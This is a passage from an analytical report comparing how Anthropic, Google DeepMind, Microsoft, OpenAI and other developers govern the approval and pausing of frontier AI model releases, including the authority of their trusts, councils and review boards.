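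The policy also sets no threshold for hacking, though it sets them for help with chemical and biological weapons, for models that might sabotage their developer's work, and for automated research. Anthropic can add other dangers to a Risk Report and deals with many of them under separate policies, but this policy does not oblige the chief executive to weigh the break-ins that worry Tern's testers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does have a threshold for cyberattacks.

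The trust's approval right may also lack legal force, a problem similar to the one at OpenAI. The right is in a policy that Anthropic calls voluntary, and Anthropic handles legal requirements that go beyond that policy in separate documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework. California may not be able to enforce the voluntary policy, so a breach might do no more than embarrass Anthropic.

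### What version 3 changed about pausing

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each level required. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, recounts that the company had to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. Eleven other companies later adopted frameworks of the same general kind.

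Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that rule. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't establish that the risk was high. A slower laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Governments had done less than the company hoped, and some safeguards for the higher levels may be impossible for one company alone. Security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible", according to a RAND report that Anthropic cites.

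These rest on an argument about competition. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers determine the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy keeps two promises to delay, both of which depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace the company's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress:

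- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Checking either condition requires a lot of knowledge about other companies' secrets, and Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell whether they apply. That alone may mean the promises are seldom triggered.

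Critics object that the remaining commitments can't be relied on much. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so it depends on trust, and that many people had relied on the earlier commitments when making important decisions. Readers also worried that the new text might discourage pausing. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

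Anthropic's reasoning about competition is respectable, and a promise that it expected to break would have been worth little. But the change made it harder for anyone inside the company to say no. An engineer who could have pointed to a threshold that a model had crossed and a safeguard that didn't exist now has to persuade the chief executive that an argument isn't strong enough. This is the "change the standard" way of getting around a refusal, although Anthropic did it openly and with the directors' approval, as its own rules required.

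In return, version 3 and its revisions improved the procedures by introducing Risk Reports and requiring the trust to approve some of them. Since April the trust can also demand an outside review of any report and must approve the reviewers. A committee is arguably better off with good information and vague thresholds than with clear thresholds and no information, but it would have been better to keep the clear thresholds as well.

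### The trustees and the November pause

The trust does well on membership and is more independent than OpenAI's committee. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had become a trustee, and stressed that trustees own no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported a further appointment in October. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so at least under the published rules, managers can't remove an awkward trustee by declining to renew the appointment.

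The trust's expertise is more doubtful. The prospectus says the trust should include expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. A central banker and an astrophysicist can ask hard questions, but neither would be an obvious choice to judge whether a determined hacker could get past Tern's refusals.

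That makes outside help important, and the trust's power to order an external review is probably its most useful one. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and at least one of them sees each section of the report almost unredacted. However, they receive the report within a week of the trust receiving it and then have 30 days to comment, and the chief executive has normally made the decision by the end of that period. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished earlier. The policy provides for regular briefings to the trustees but not for staff of their own. In the August report, the chapter on misaligned models alone runs to nearly 70 pages, or about three and a half hours of reading at three minutes a page. It also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, the model family being assessed, which may interest trustees but can hardly count as independent.

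The trust has no publicly known record of refusing or delaying anything. The company's new annual report on its public benefit ends with a commentary by the trustees, according to its contents page (Anthropic, 2026). That commentary could easily include a list of the reports the trustees approved, questioned or sent out for review.

A recent decision to pause model releases at Anthropic came from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. On 30 November 2026 he announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier and had begun presenting its shares to investors the day after that release, according to its *Announcements*.

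A pause in the middle of a flotation is strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders will hold models back when it is commercially awkward.

ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) expects the demand for profits after the flotation to test Anthropic's founding commitment, and the pause was an early test of it. We learn much less about oversight from the pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive, describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, which usually means the company is also free to reverse them.

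Anthropic therefore meets half of the one-way rule for research ethics boards, since its managers can be more cautious without asking anybody. The other half would require them to get an independent body's consent before restarting, but the policy requires the trust's consent only if marginal risk plays a major role in the argument. The reported pause also concerns general release, so staff, and perhaps selected customers, could keep using an unreleased model.

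Amodei has also let in embedded evaluators, outsiders who test models from inside the company with access similar to an employee's. If these evaluators are allowed to talk to the trustees, they could tell them a good deal that a written report leaves out.

### Google DeepMind's forum and councils

Google DeepMind is the part of Google that builds the Gemini models. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, describes the bodies that review these models, and the company's Frontier Safety Framework adds others.

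| Body | What it does | Who belongs to it | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Approves model releases | Not stated | Apparently, but Google doesn't mention overrides |
| Safety councils in the framework | Approve response plans for models that reach an alert threshold | Not stated | Perhaps, for dangerous models |
| AGI Futures Council | Gives advice on the long-term effects of very advanced AI | Google's senior managers and Alphabet directors | No |

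The forum comes closest to having a veto. Google writes that the forum "approves model releases", which, read literally, means a model can't be released without its approval. That would put the forum at the top of the scale. But the description is only part of one sentence in a report meant to show the company in a good light, and it doesn't mention a quorum, a vote, or what happens if the head of Google DeepMind disagrees with the forum's decision. If the forum consists of managers who answer to that person, its approval is a step in management's own procedure, which management can presumably change.

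Google named the Responsibility and Safety Council in its answer to the transparency index. The framework's February 2025 version names two others, an AGI Safety Council at Google DeepMind and a Trust and Safety Compliance Council at Google. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most tasks.) Under the framework, Google can't generally release a model that has reached a dangerous capability until a suitable governance body finds the safety case adequate. Google doesn't specify which body, so outsiders can't check who its members are or whether it met.

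No public document seems to give any of these bodies a veto that Google's top managers couldn't override. The forum and the councils may well bind the product teams, which has some value because most of the pressure for an early launch comes from those teams.

The AGI Futures Council has the least power of the bodies examined here, although its members are the most powerful. Alphabet's directors can give orders to Google's managers when they act as a board, but on this council they only offer "perspectives and recommendations". Google could make it a serious oversight body by having the directors on it form a committee with authority over releases. Under the White House accord, the company should soon have a committee of directors with some of the information needed for that role.

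Google's result on scope is mixed. It reviews models separately from the applications built on them, which go through its launch software, expert risk reviews and various specialised forums. Tern itself would go to the Launch Review forum, but connecting Tern to a web browser would probably count as an application. That division is reasonable for a company with hundreds of products, as long as someone notices when an application makes a model more dangerous. It is less clear how the process covers internal use. In a 2025 report to the OECD, Google described a gradual rollout that starts with testing inside the company, moves to trusted outsiders and then reaches a small share of users. Staff may therefore be working with a model well before the forum approves its release.

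The reviewers should have enough evidence. One of Google's testing teams completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. Google also gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 and obtained assessments of the model from outside firms such as Apollo Research. External groups design their own tests, and their results go periodically to Google's governance groups. How much outsiders can find depends on their time. When they tested Gemini 1.5, some worked full-time and others only one or two days a week.

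Google published a report on why it judged Gemini 3 safe to deploy, which is more than many developers do. But while it publishes its reasons for approving releases, it doesn't list the releases it delayed or refused, so outsiders can't tell whether the forum is strict or lenient.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, partly because they didn't want a single company to control very powerful AI, and that Google had ended the talks. Google's current oversight bodies are all inside the company that would profit from a release.

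### Microsoft's sensitive uses

Microsoft's main review process is based more on how people will use a system than on what the model can do. Under its 2022 Responsible AI Standard, teams must report a planned system to the Office of Responsible AI if the system could affect someone's legal position or opportunities in life, cause physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft calls these sensitive uses. The office then sets requirements for the team.

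This trigger is broad in some ways. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to stop eating would fall under psychological injury, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves such harm to other policies. Tern would also qualify, because a hospital network outage can harm patients. The process starts at the planning stage, so it can affect design decisions. However, it is much less suited to a general-purpose model that has no particular use yet. It also relies on the team that wants to build the system to report it.

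The reviews have changed products. After one review, Microsoft restricted access to a tool that imitates a person's voice, limited what customers could do with it, and added checks that the speaker had taken part willingly. That decision went beyond evaluating risk and had commercial costs. According to Microsoft's 2024 transparency report, the office handled about 300 cases in 2023, more than one every working day, so most of them must have been reviewed fairly quickly.

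Microsoft added a Frontier Governance Framework for the most capable models in February 2025. Staff test whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks and whether it can work autonomously, then write a recommendation on whether to deploy it. Executive officers, or people they delegate, make the final decision. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce. This is a plainer commitment than the one Anthropic now makes, but the same executives judge whether the risk has been sufficiently reduced. Microsoft expected to review the framework every six months, so a later version may exist.

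On the authority test, Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI can bind product teams but is subject to senior executives' decisions. A board committee oversees the company's responsible AI policies, but the 2025 framework doesn't reserve any release decisions for it. Microsoft's leader was not among the six who signed the White House accord, so the company hasn't promised a board committee on audits.

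### The Deployment Safety Board

In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review OpenAI's most advanced models. The two companies defined capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release and before Microsoft put it into a product. By Microsoft's account, the board reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

The design was clever in principle, because each company had people who understood the technology but didn't work for the other. Tern's developer would find it much harder to hide a crashed test server from a partner's engineers than from part-time directors. But both partners earned money from the same releases, so neither had much reason to hold out for a delay.

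The test in India showed that the board could do little when one partner went ahead without it. In June 2024 The New York Times reported an account by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who said the test took place in 2022 and involved a new version of Microsoft's Bing search engine. Microsoft at first denied that the trial had used any OpenAI model, but later acknowledged that Bing had run small trials with an early version of what became GPT-4 without the board's prior review.

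Microsoft's correction matters more than the original accusation because it removes most of the doubt about what happened. The company's first answer was wrong, which is also slightly alarming. Either the people who spoke for Microsoft didn't know which model its search engine had been running, or the company had no record they could easily check. With a register of deployments and the date of each approval, they could have found the answer in minutes.

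On the scale of authority, the board seems to have had an approval right that worked only when someone asked for its approval. Kokotajlo also said that the board did nothing to stop the wider launch after it learned that Bing was behaving strangely towards users. If so, the board failed twice, and lack of information explains only the first failure. There is no public sign that either company was penalized for skipping the review.

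It is unclear whether the Deployment Safety Board still exists. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI appears to have announced its end, but recent evidence that it meets is lacking. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves no obvious place for a joint board. Microsoft now builds its own models and also sells Anthropic's, and a board shared with OpenAI would be an odd place to review either. Until one of the companies publishes something current about the board, a judge should treat it as a historical example and give neither company credit for it.

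### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Other leading developers disclose even less about who approves a release. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of 2025 gives the decision to a leadership team, which can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model, but it doesn't establish an independent body to check that team. xAI's framework of the same year assigns "risk owners" to manage particular dangers but doesn't specify who can refuse a launch. Alibaba and DeepSeek were among 17 Chinese companies that signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024, though neither seems to have published the charter of a body that approves its models. Since 2023, China has required developers to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many generative AI services to the Chinese public. No American company in this comparison needs binding outside approval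 of this kind for an ordinary release. But the Chinese rules focus heavily on political content and cover services to the public in China, so they provide much less assurance about hacking or about model weights that a company publishes for anyone to download.
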